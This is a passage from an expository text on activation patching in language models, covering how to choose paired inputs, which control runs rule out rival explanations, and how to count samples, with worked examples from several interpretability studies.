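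If the transplant is meant to leave a coin in Box A and a key in Box B, the target comes from ordinary stories with that arrangement. No ordinary story can provide a target if the combined world is impossible, for example if the same apple is in two boxes.

Giving this loss a small weight reduced divergence in a 7-billion-parameter language model without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In the synthetic task, a version of the loss applied only to the variables' subspaces reduced the measured divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 and improved accuracy on the other group of classes. Grant and colleagues warn that smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and they have no general method for identifying harmful cases.

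### A null result in detail

*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* tried to transplant an intermediate number in Qwen3.5-9B. The study is mainly about images, but this experiment uses short text programs. In the example described earlier, the base sets a number to 2, then adds 3, and the predicted answer is 15.

The researchers used 16 pairs and replaced one token's activation at a time, at three positions in each of eight layers, for a total of 384 transplants.

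| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Predicted answers | 0 of 384 |
| Changed answers | 13 of 384 |
| Average change in the log-probability of the predicted answer | +0.004 (95% interval −0.035 to 0.037) |
| Average change in the log-probability of the base's correct answer | −0.053 (95% interval −0.087 to −0.016) |

The transplants had some effect, but there is no sign that they carried the intermediate number. The pairs don't seem to be the main problem. When the researchers copied activations from each base back into the same base as a check, the model gave its usual answers, and 112 of 128 were correct, corresponding to 14 of the 16 bases. In similar programs, the model reported the intermediate number correctly in all 96 cases when the question clearly identified the number.

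The choice of sites is a more likely problem. All three positions come before the instructions on answer format, so the researchers never replaced the activation at the token where the answer begins. At that token, the model could still attend to "exactly 2" in the base's text. One of the eight layers was the network's last, where an activation at an earlier token can no longer affect the answer, so 48 of the 384 transplants could not have succeeded.

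The total also overstates the evidence, because the same 16 pairs appear at every site. Even if the pairs were independent, no successes in 16 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 17% at any one site. The pairs are not fully independent, because they come from only ten families of programs.

A second experiment in the study used images of rooms. The model counted objects such as cabinets correctly in 100 of 160 cases, but in 50 of these it gave the wrong total after two described changes. When the prompt also stated the starting count, it answered all 50 correctly. The researchers therefore tried to transplant the benefit of that extra sentence. They used two kinds of source, or donor:

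| Source | What it adds to the base's prompt |
|---|---|
| Initial-state donor | the correct starting count |
| Sham donor | the same number, described as an unrelated bookkeeping value |

If the initial-state donor helps more than the sham, the transplant carries more than the number. The researchers tried 32 combinations of layer and position on 25 cases, then tested the two most promising on 17 cases from other rooms. Neither corrected any of the 17 answers. At the better combination, the initial-state donor raised the log-probability of the right answer by 0.036 more than the sham did (95% interval −0.003 to 0.079).

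In these cases, the model can use the starting count when the prompt states it, so the failed transplant doesn't show that the count is irrelevant to the answer. The sentence that states the count has no counterpart in the base prompt, so the researchers had to transplant at later tokens that both prompts share. The useful information may never have reached any one of those tokens.

The experiment with intermediate numbers lacks a sham donor that mentions the same number in an unrelated role. This control would matter most if some transplants had succeeded, because it could show whether they carried the intermediate state or just a number. The study's negative conclusion covers only the tested single-token transplants and doesn't rule out other ways of storing or changing the number.

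### Telling a false failure from a true negative

A true negative is easier to defend if transplants with the same pairs produce the predicted answer at another site. This shows that the model answers the pairs well enough, the worlds lead to different answers, and the measure can detect a change. Oh and Demberg have this evidence for their negative result at the full stop after the swap, because their transplants worked at the object's first mention and at the final colon. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* has no site where the transplant worked, so its failures could come from either the method or the model.

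Other kinds of evidence can support a true negative. Tang and colleagues concluded that models gather the relevant facts only once the question names a box. At the final "the", their linear probes could tell whether the story had mentioned an object but usually not which box held it. The probes were less accurate at the full stop after the last operation. They could therefore read some information from the activations, but they did not find a full record of the boxes. A model could still store such a record in a form that a linear probe misses, or spread it over several tokens. Transplanting all the story's tokens can include a spread-out record, but it also replaces the words that state the facts, so a success would not show that the model had updated its record before the question.

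## Should two inputs differ in one variable or in many?

Transplanting a whole activation carries over every difference between the two inputs that is encoded at that site. If the inputs differ only in what Box A holds, the transplant can carry that fact and anything the model has computed from it, but nothing about Box B. Such pairs are therefore well suited to finding where a difference travels through the network. Jenner and colleagues used their filtered chess positions this way, changing one piece and looking for the squares where the change mattered.

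The argument for changing many variables applies when a researcher transplants a subspace. A researcher who claims that a subspace holds the contents of Box A also claims that it doesn't hold the contents of Box B. If Box B holds the same object in both inputs, a transplant can't test the second claim, because any information about Box B would be replaced with identical information. The source input therefore needs a different object in Box B too. Transplanting the right subspace should then change the answer about Box A but not the answer about Box B.

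### Adding three numbers

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, each between 1 and 10. In one causal model of how the network might do this, the intermediate sum is $P = X + Y$ and the answer is $P + Z$.

| | X | Y | Z | P | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
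| Base | 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Source | 3 | 9 | 7 | 12 | 19 |
| Base with the source's P | 4 | 2 | 8 | **12** | **20** |

The paper gives the source's intermediate sum as 11, but 3 + 9 is 12. The predicted answer, 20, differs from the answers to both inputs, so an output of 20 can't be a copy of either one.

If the source differs from the base only in $X$, as in (3, 2, 8), transplanting $P$ gives 5 + 8 = 13 and transplanting $X$ alone gives 3 + 2 + 8 = 13, which is also the source's own answer. The researcher can find out which sites carry something that depends on $X$ but, because the answers are all the same, can't tell whether those sites hold $X$, the intermediate sum $P$ or the total.

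In general, if $S$ is the set of numbers whose contribution the site carries, the transplanted run should give

$$\text{answer} = \sum_i b_i + \sum_{i \in S} (s_i - b_i)$$

where $b_i$ and $s_i$ are the numbers in the base and the source. With three numbers there are eight possible sets, and a pair separates all of them only if they lead to eight different answers.

| What the site carries | Source (3, 2, 8) | Source (3, 9, 7) | Source (3, 9, 6) |
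|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| X | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Y | 14 | 21 | 21 |
| Z | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| X and Y | 13 | **20** | 20 |
| X and Z | 13 | 12 | 11 |
| Y and Z | 14 | **20** | 19 |
| All three | 13 | 19 | 18 |

Changing many variables doesn't guarantee that sites holding different quantities will produce different answers. In the original pair, $X$ and $Z$ both fall by 1, so a site that holds $Y + Z$ also produces 20. Lowering the source's $Z$ to 6 removes the coincidence. Drawing many pairs at random has much the same effect. $X$ and $P$ predict the same answer only when $Y$ is the same in both inputs, which happens in 10% of random pairs. $X + Y$ and $Y + Z$ predict the same answer in 6.7% of them.

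A site that holds the sum $X + Y$ and one that holds $X$ and $Y$ separately give the same answer whatever numbers are chosen, so a researcher also has to check whether $X$ can be replaced alone. Pîslar and colleagues did this with DAS, searching each layer for a 256-dimensional subspace for every number and every partial sum. In the first four layers, they could replace $X$, $Y$ or $Z$ separately with high accuracy. By layer 11, they could replace only the total. In the layers between, replacing $X + Y$ worked better than replacing the other partial sums, probably because the causal mask gives the network access to $X$ but not $Z$ when it processes $Y$. Replacing the total worked perfectly in every layer, but this is a weak test of the method, because replacing everything that affects the answer always gives the source's answer.

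### Replacing words or adding noise

In much of the early work on locating facts, researchers added random noise to the vectors for the key words instead of using a second world. This removes the information in those vectors without replacing it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with replacing the words, for example changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". Unlike noise, word replacement gives the corrupted prompt its own answer, "Rome".

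They ran both methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. At the last token of the landmark's name, they restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, which earlier work had taken as a sign of where the model recalls facts. With word replacement, the peak almost disappeared. When they varied the number of neighbouring layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with word replacement. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, word replacement gave the sharper result.

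Results from prompts about Mary and John suggest a reason. In an ordinary run of GPT-2 small, the attention heads that copy the answer give the right name 58% of their attention on average. When Zhang and Nanda swapped in the other name, these heads behaved as usual, but with the names' roles exchanged. When they added noise instead, the heads gave one name 26% of their attention and the other 21%. They then restored the values of earlier heads that guide the copying, which brought back all of the right name's lead after the swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

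Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the network into states that ordinary text never produces. They recommend replacing words wherever possible and using noise only when no similar word has the right number of tokens. They don't claim that the results with noise are illusory.

Which word is changed also matters. Changing only the final name before the answer missed most of the three heads that copy the answer, while changing the two earlier names revealed all three with almost every technique. A set of sentences from *MIB* helps explain this. The original sentence opens with Nick and John, in that order, at a car dealership and ends with "Nick offered a nail to", so the answer is "John".

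| Order of the names | Names changed | Who offers the nail | That person's place in the opening | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick, John, Nick | none | Nick | first | John |
| Nick, John, John | 1 | **John** | **second** | **Nick** |
| John, Nick, Nick | 2 | Nick | **second** | John |
| John, Nick, John | 3 | **John** | first | **Nick** |

The smallest change to the text alters two variables, the person's identity and their position in the opening. Changing the identity alone requires changing all three names. *MIB* uses the three altered sentences together to separate the two signals in four attention heads. When each whole head was assigned to one variable, the best split gave position to three heads and identity to the fourth, but transplanting subspaces of the heads matched the causal model more closely.

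### A carry or a tens digit?

The clearest case of a one-variable pair giving a misleading result also comes from *MIB*, which tests whether language models carry the one when they add two-digit numbers. In 17 + 75 = 92, the last digits add up to 12, so there is a carry. In 11 + 71 = 82, they add up to 2, so there isn't. The tens digits of the inputs are the same in both sums, and so is the last digit of the answer. Keeping this much fixed is meant to reduce side effects, but it also makes the carry inseparable from the tens digit of the answer. A random pair, such as 17 + 25 = 42 and 30 + 47 = 77, separates them:

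| What the site carries | Base 17 + 75, source 11 + 71 | Base 17 + 25, source 30 + 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92 | 42 |
| The carry | **82** | **32** |
| The tens digit of the answer | **82** | 72 |
| The whole answer | **82** | 77 |

When the paired inputs differed only in the carry, transplants at the last token in the middle layers of Llama-3.1 8B seemed to locate the carry. *MIB* calls the same test with random pairs "a total failure". That location probably held the tens digit of the answer instead.

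In about half of random pairs, both sums have a carry or neither does, so the transplant shouldn't change the answer, and a site that doesn't store the carry would pass. *MIB* therefore uses equal numbers of random and carry-only pairs. It leaves open whether the models lack a carry variable or store it in a form that a linear subspace can't capture.

The benchmark fixes the source for each base in advance, so that different methods are tested on the same pairs. It offers several types of source, because a type that isolates one variable may not isolate another. Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question in the base is the fourth option, D. If the source only moves that answer to third place, transplanting either its position or its letter should produce "C". If the source also labels the options E, Z, F and L, transplanting the position should still produce "C", the third letter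 in the base, while transplanting the letter should produce "F".

### When one word changes several facts

Some variables are hard to change one at a time in ordinary text. Replacing Paris with Tokyo changes the country, the continent and the language. Replacing it with Montreal keeps the language but still changes the other two. *MIB* treats the three attributes as separate variables, and each of its questions is about one of them. If a transplant is supposed to move only the language, the answer to a question about the language should change to the source's, and the answer to a question about the continent should remain the base's.

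Half the questions ask about the attribute that the transplant targets, and half ask about another attribute. Transplanting the whole city moves every attribute, so it should pass only about half the tests. A transplant with no effect should also pass about half. To do much better, a method has to move the targeted attribute and leave the others in place.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition on the same benchmark. Only one team entered the part on locating variables, and both of its methods add a non-linear step to DAS. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in Llama-3.1 8B at the best layer. The last column shows the simpler of the team's two methods.

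| Variable | Whole activation | DAS | DAS with a non-linear step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 62% | 83% | 89% |
| Country | 53% | 64% | 79% |
| Language | 57% | 70% | 79% |
| Carry in addition | 45% | 65% | 65% |

The new method improved the results for cities but not for the carry. The team's more flexible method did about equally well on cities, but they didn't submit a result for it on addition. One team's results can't settle whether the carry variable exists. Arad and colleagues also warn that a flexible non-linear method may learn to compute a variable itself instead of finding it in the model, a problem shared by powerful probes. A higher score on pairs with many differences is good evidence of separation, but further checks have to show that the language model, rather than the method, separated the variables.

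### What an average accuracy hides

If 70% of transplants give the predicted answer, the causal model might be right for most inputs, or it might be wrong but happen to predict many answers correctly. Pîslar and colleagues address this by assigning different inputs to different causal models. For example, the network might add $X$ and $Y$ first for some inputs, and $Y$ and $Z$ first for others. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, no single causal model in their main comparisons explained more than about half of the inputs with perfect accuracy, while combinations of models explained 75% or 88%.

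Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, published in May, instead let the transplants determine the groups. They call two inputs $i$ and $j$ *interchange-consistent* if transplants in both directions give the predicted answer for every variable $V$ in the causal model:

$$M_{Z \leftarrow Z(i)}(j) = H_{V \leftarrow V(i)}(j) \quad\text{and}\quad M_{Z \leftarrow Z(j)}(i) = H_{V \leftarrow V(j)}(i)$$

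The method has four steps:

1. The researcher keeps only inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. A search such as DAS finds a site that seems to hold the variable.
3. The researcher makes transplants between all pairs of inputs and looks for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are interchange-consistent.
4. A classifier learns to predict which group a new input belongs to, which tests whether the grouping holds beyond the inputs that produced it.

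The last step matters because anyone who selects inputs on which transplants work will get a high accuracy on those inputs. The third step takes a lot of compute, because 512 inputs form about 131,000 pairs and each pair needs two transplants.

Li and colleagues first tried the method on a version of GPT-2 small trained to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are each true half the time. DAS found an early site that seemed to hold the final answer, with about 78% accuracy. The grouping split the inputs by whether A and B were both true. When A and B aren't both true, the answer is C, so a site that holds only C seems to hold the answer.

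The 78% is in fact close to what a perfect record of C would produce. If C is true in the source, the predicted answer and the transplanted run's answer are both "true". If C is false, they agree only when "A and B" has the same value in both inputs, which happens in five cases out of eight. The expected accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{5}{8} = \tfrac{13}{16} \approx 81\%$$

The site was probably a good record of one part of the answer, though a researcher who saw only the average might have described it as a weak or noisy record of the whole answer. Li and colleagues split the answer into two parts, "A and B" and C, and applied the method again to an early site for "A and B". This time the groups separated according to A.

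High consistency within a group can also be trivial. Whenever A and B are both true, the answer is "true" whatever C is. Within that group, the base answer, the source answer and the predicted answer are all "true", so a site that carries no information would pass every test.

The same problem affects their experiment on cities in Llama-3.1 8B. The prompts in each pair differ only in the city name, as in "People in San Francisco speak" and "People in Paris speak". The researchers trained a subspace to change the language while leaving the country, the continent and other attributes alone, but its accuracy on new examples was only 14.3%. The grouping produced one set of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an accuracy of about 98%. But a transplant between two English-speaking cities isn't supposed to change the language, so the 98% shows mainly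 that the transplant does no damage. The failure between groups is the useful finding, because there the subspace had to replace one language with another.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues, whose pairs separate position from two other retrieval signals, had found that position works best as a retrieval signal at the ends of a list. Li and colleagues tested position alone in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, using lists of people, containers and drinks with ten people in each list. Only 24% of all input pairs were interchange-consistent. The consistent group consisted mostly of questions about the first three people and the last one, while questions about the fourth to the ninth fell outside it. This matches the earlier finding, although Li and colleagues' method had no information about which positions to compare.

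Most pairs within this group involve different positions, so the predicted answer usually differs from the base input's answer, and a site that carries nothing would fail the test. When the researchers selected new inputs by position alone, transplants between them were 90% accurate. Selecting them with a classifier that read features of the model's activations raised this to 98%, so position in the list doesn't fully determine where the causal model works. These experiments mostly use causal models with a single variable, and Li and colleagues expect large consistent groups to be harder to find when several variables interact.

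## Which control runs rule out other explanations?

A transplant may produce the predicted answer because of the intended variable, or because of a difference in wording, a copied position or disruption to the model. A control run is a transplant for which the intended explanation and a rival one lead to different predictions.

| Control | How the researcher builds it | Rival explanation | Result if the variable is what moved |
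|---|---|---|---|
| Copy into itself | Save the base's own activation and write it back | The copying procedure changes the answer | Exactly the base's answer |
| Same value, new wording or history | Use a source that gives the variable the base's value in other words or through other events | The wording or the history changes the answer | The base's answer |
| Same facts, another order | Reorder the base's facts | The site carries places in a list | The base's answer |
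| Irrelevant change | Change only a fact that the question doesn't depend on | The site carries some other fact | The base's answer |
| Unrelated source | Use a different text with the same form and length, and its own value for the variable | Any foreign activation has the same effect | The answer that the unrelated text's value predicts |
| Random change | Add a random vector as long as the difference between the source and base activations | Any disturbance of that size has the same effect | The predicted answer doesn't appear |
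| Site that nothing reads | Use the real source at a site with no route to the output | A programming error lets the change reach the answer another way | Exactly the base's answer |

Five of the seven controls should leave the base input's answer unchanged. Any transplant at a site that carries no relevant information would do the same, so these controls are informative only alongside a real transplant that changes the answer as predicted. Sham donors, rewrites of rewrites and the absent-word test are versions of these controls for particular experiments.

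In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) used the second control to show that an apparent transfer of addition was false. He copied the output of an attention head in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from a prompt about adding clock times into one about subtracting them, and the log-probability of the source's answer rose by 1.209. It rose by more, 1.338, when the source asked for the same operation as the base in a different surface form. The head seems to carry something general about the prompt rather than the operation.

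If a model sometimes gives different answers to the same text, the researcher also needs to know how often. In *Which Differences Matter?*, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) sent three wordings of each question to a commercial decision service, each more than once. The answers varied more between wordings than between repeats, so random variation alone didn't explain the differences between wordings.

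### A network with known connections

In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) ran five of these controls on a network in which they could list every route from the site to the output. The paper concerns a theory that information becomes conscious when a shared "workspace" broadcasts it to specialised processes that use it. He and Wu wanted to know whether parts of a network compute with the information they receive or merely pass on a finished answer.

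The language model AFGW has 6.9 million parameters and four modules. One module reads only who holds each object, another reads only where each person is, and the other two read no facts. The model computes each token of its answer in four rounds. In every round, each module writes a packet of numbers, and all modules receive a weighted mixture of the packets. This broadcast is the only connection between modules.

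To answer "Where is the football?", the model has to combine a fact from each memory. In one pair, the worlds are:

| | Base | Source | Combined world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the football | Jeff | Bill | **Bill** |
| Where Jeff is | room | not needed | room |
| Where Bill is | hospital | kitchen | **hospital** |
| Answer | room | kitchen | **hospital** |

He and Wu replaced the first module's third-round packet with the corresponding packet from the source. The answer should be "room" if the second module ignores the packet, "kitchen" if the packet contains a finished answer, and "hospital" if the packet identifies Bill and the second module looks him up in its own memory.

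Four trained models each ran 512 cases. After the transplant, they gave the combined world's answer in 1,990 of the 2,048 cases (97.2%), the source's answer in 20, and the base's answer in 15. Without a transplant, they gave the combined world's answer in nine cases.

### What the five controls found

He and Wu ran some of the controls on other versions of the network:

| Run | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
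| Packet copied into itself | four main models | 0 of 2,048 answers changed |
| Packet from the fourth round, which nothing reads | four main models | 0 of 2,048 answers changed |
| Source with the same facts in another order | four models with less training | 13 to 32 of 128 answers changed in each |
| Random change of equal size | two models with a second connection between modules | 3 and 2 of 512 answers became the predicted one, compared with 76 and 134 for the real packet |

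The control with reordered facts did not give the result in the first table. He and Wu traced this to the way their modules read memory, which favours the last record that matches a query. They then trained two models that read memory in a way that doesn't depend on order. Reordering the facts didn't change either model's answers, and the real transplant still gave the predicted answer in 392 and 426 of 512 cases. The main result therefore didn't depend on the sensitivity to order that the failed control had revealed in the original network.

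The fifth control changes a fact that is irrelevant to the question. If the question is who holds the football, the source input keeps the same holders and changes the people's locations. In a similar check, He and Wu used a version where one module supplies the holder to three others, which report the person's location, colour and access rights. Changing the facts in one of these three modules' memories never changed the other two modules' answers, in 1,024 comparisons for each of two models.

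A source with a third value gives a stricter test than random noise. In 586 further cases, the source input gave the football to another person, Cara. After the transplant, the model output Cara's location in the base input in 572 of them. General disruption would be very unlikely to produce the right person's location so often.

He and Wu also used a random control that was expected to preserve the transplant's effect. When they kept the transplanted packet but restored the second module's original memory queries, the original answer returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. To test whether any change to the queries would disrupt the transplant, they also made random changes of the same size, and the predicted answer still appeared in 1,890 cases. The packet therefore appears to work by changing which person the second module looks up.

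### Testing the method on known mechanisms

A positive control tests whether the method can recognise a mechanism known to be present, whereas the controls so far test whether a success is genuine. He and Wu built two networks that can only forward a finished answer and two that have to combine facts. The transplant gave the source's answer in all 2,048 cases for the forwarding networks and the combined answer in all 2,048 cases for the combining networks.

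Another control used two models with the same architecture, trained on different data so that one learned to forward answers and the other to combine facts. When the source differed from the base only in who held each object, the source and the combined world had the same answer. Both models gave that answer after the transplant in 512 of 512 cases, so this test could not distinguish them. When the source and the combined world had different answers, the forwarding model always gave the source's answer and the combining model always gave the combined world's.

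These results are unusually clean because He and Wu designed the network for the test. They tried a similar transplant in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained transformer, by replacing the activation at a name that the model later looks up in a table of codes. The model gave the predicted answer in 71 of 128 cases, up from 12.

### Comparison with the combined world

A transplant can work perfectly and still give a wrong answer if the model can't answer the question about the combined world. As with Csordás and colleagues' letter sequences, the researcher can check this by running the model, without a transplant, on an input that describes the combined world. In the football example, that input says that Bill holds the football and is in the hospital.

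In the four main models, the transplanted run gave the same answer as this ordinary run in 2,021 of 2,048 cases, including cases where both were wrong. The comparison matters more for the four models with less training, which answered only about 70% of the base questions correctly:

| Result of the transplant in these models | Cases out of 2,048 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer for the combined world | 1,371 (67%) |
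| The model's own answer to the combined world | 1,908 (93%) |

If $t$ is the first number and $a$ the second, at least $a - t$ of the wrong answers are mistakes that the model also makes without a transplant. Here, that is at least 537 of the 677 wrong answers. A researcher who scored only correct answers would have attributed most of the model's ordinary errors to the transplant.

If the model gives the same answer to the base world and the combined world, a transplant that does nothing will also match the combined-world answer. Agreement is therefore informative only where the two answers differ, and the researcher should report it alongside the share of predicted answers that are correct.

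### When beating a random change isn't enough

Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) studied nine mixture-of-experts models in *RouteVerify*. Layers in these models contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores the experts to decide which to use. The models judged whether a step in a mathematical solution was correct. Each of the 290 pairs contained a correct solution and one whose first error was in the step being judged.

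A probe could distinguish correct from incorrect steps using the router's scores. Du and colleagues then replaced those scores in every routed layer and at every token of the step:

| Source of the router's scores | Share of judgments reversed, across the nine models |
|---|---|
| The same solution | 0% |
| A random change of equal size | 3% to 11% |
| The other solution in the pair | 6% to 23% |
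| A matched solution to another problem | 7% to 35% |

The matched solution had the same correctness label as the one it replaced and, where possible, the same type of error at a similar point. It reversed more judgments than the paired solution in all nine models, so the effect wasn't specific to the pair. The paired solution had a larger average effect than the random change in all nine, although only barely in one. That difference doesn't show that the router's scores transferred the correctness of the step.

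Du and colleagues warn against this conclusion. A small random effect shows that the size of the change doesn't explain the result, but a structured change that has nothing to do with correctness could still do so. Suppose a model's score is positive when it favours "incorrect" and negative when it favours "correct":

| Solution | Score before | Score after a transplant that halves the model's confidence |
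|---|---|---|
| Correct | −2 | −1 |
| Incorrect | +2 | +1 |

Both scores moved towards the other solution's label, although the transplant carried no information about either. Activations from a real text may well weaken a model's confidence more than random noise does.

To remove this effect, Du and colleagues kept the base fixed and compared two sources. If $M$ is the score, $r$ the base, and $E$ and $C$ the incorrect and correct solutions to another problem, the contrast is

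$$D = M(r \leftarrow E) - M(r \leftarrow C)$$

A general loss of confidence affects both terms of the contrast equally, so it cancels out. Replacing router scores in all layers gave a clearly positive average contrast in only one of the nine models. Replacing the residual stream at one layer and one token gave a positive average contrast for both correct and incorrect bases in eight models. The test can therefore detect a transfer of correctness, although the two experiments replaced different numbers of layers and tokens.

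The correct and incorrect sources also differ in wording. To control for this, Du and colleagues compared two sources with the same label, where a simple word-based classifier rated one as more likely to contain an error. In one model, OLMoE, this difference in wording produced about two-thirds of the original effect. Six of the eight models they could test passed all three criteria for this control.

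### Building a stronger random control

A single random vector is a weak comparison because its effect depends on luck. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) used 32 random vectors of exactly the same length for each real one. If the real vector were no different from the random ones, it would have the largest effect of the 33 only about 3% of the time. The study also included four runs that should change nothing, including one that wrote an activation back immediately and one that saved and reloaded it first.

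Most random directions have little to do with the differences that ordinary texts produce. *SteerCheck* (2026), which concerns adding directions to activations to change a model's behaviour, points out that such a control preserves only the size of the change. It describes two stronger controls. One draws random directions from the eight dimensions in which ordinary activations vary most. The other applies when the real direction is an average of differences $d_i$ between $n$ pairs of inputs, and flips the sign of each difference at random:

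$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i d_i, \qquad \epsilon_i = \pm 1$$

The control direction comes from the same activations as the real direction, but the differences no longer consistently point from one value of the variable to the other. It may still overlap with the real direction by chance.

Researchers can also vary the site of the transplant. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* compares the chosen attention heads with an equal number of random heads outside the proposed circuit, at the same positions. If both sets work equally well, the experiment hasn't localized the variable to the chosen heads.

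### Choosing and counting the pairs

Controls can't correct for a biased choice of pairs. In one study, He and Wu computed the base, source and combined answers from the lists of facts and kept only cases where all three differed. They never used the model's answers to choose cases, and they fixed the cases, the site and the measures before evaluating the main models. Du and colleagues set aside another 290 pairs and left them unused.

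Keeping only pairs that the model answers correctly also leaves fewer pairs. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) aims for 100 pairs per experiment, but this filter leaves some of its experiments with fewer. He and Wu included wrong answers in every total. A researcher who filters can report results with and without the filter, along with the number of pairs removed.

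Repeated transplants on the same pair are not independent observations, so the earlier experiment's 384 transplants on 16 pairs do not provide 384 independent samples. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) doesn't count repeated runs of the same text as new samples, and it groups each question with its reversed version. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all the texts generated from it. In one of its measurements, treating every row as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

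He and Wu's 2,048 cases also overlap. Two models share each set of 512 cases, so there are only 1,024 different bases. These fall into 32 groups, and the bases within each group use the same few people, objects and places. The 290 pairs in *RouteVerify* come from 235 mathematical problems. To calculate a 95% confidence interval, Du and colleagues drew 235 problems at random, with replacement, and averaged the results for every pair from each problem they drew. They did this 50,000 times and took the range that contained the middle 95% of the averages.

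Changing the facts but keeping the sentence template doesn't test whether a result depends on the template. He and Wu's transplant gave the predicted answer in 1,969 of 2,048 cases from new worlds, and in 973 of 1,024 cases from worlds with twice as many people, objects and places, but all of these worlds were described with the same sentence patterns. Quirke notes that his experiments also use fixed templates and leave other wordings untested.

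*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) repeated its main test on 24 new prompts, with the criteria fixed in advance, and reports that the result held in each of eight templates. Results for each template can reveal a failure that an overall average could hide. A stricter test would choose the site using some templates and measure the effect only on others.

### The controls for one box story

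Take this base:

> Box A holds the apple. Box B holds the key. Box A holds the

The source is:

> Box A holds the coin. Box B holds the ring. Box A holds the

Suppose transplanting the middle-layer activation at the second full stop changes the answer from "apple" to "coin". The question comes later, so this activation can't contain a finished answer. The researcher's explanation is that it records what Box A holds. Every run below uses the same question about Box A.

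| Run | Facts in the source | Expected answer | Result that would support the rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real transplant | Box A holds the coin. Box B holds the ring. | **coin** | |
| Copy into itself | Box A holds the apple. Box B holds the key. | apple | any change in the scores |
| New wording | Box A contains the apple. Box B contains the key. | apple | another answer |
| Another order | Box B holds the key. Box A holds the apple. | apple | key |
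| Irrelevant change | Box A holds the apple. Box B holds the ring. | apple | ring |
| Unrelated source | Box A holds the lamp. Box B holds the shoe. | **lamp** | "coin" gains on "apple" as much as in the real transplant |
| Random change | none | apple | "coin" gains on "apple" as much as in the real transplant |
| Site that nothing reads (the same full stop after the last layer) | Box A holds the coin. Box B holds the ring. | apple | any change in the scores |

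In the real pair, Box A comes first in both texts, so the result would be "coin" whether the site records the contents of Box A or the first object mentioned. If the control run with the boxes in another order gives "key", the site may record the first object mentioned instead.

The combined world has the coin in Box A and the key in Box B. The researcher can give the model a text describing this world directly and check that it answers "coin" when asked about Box A. Repeating the real transplant with a question about Box B tests whether the site carries anything besides the contents of Box A. The model should answer "key" if the site records only Box A, and "ring" if it also records Box B.

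Running all eight transplants on 100 such stories gives at most 100 independent cases, not 800. If half of the stories use a different sentence pattern, such as "The apple is in Box A", the researcher can use one half to choose the layer and the other half to test it.
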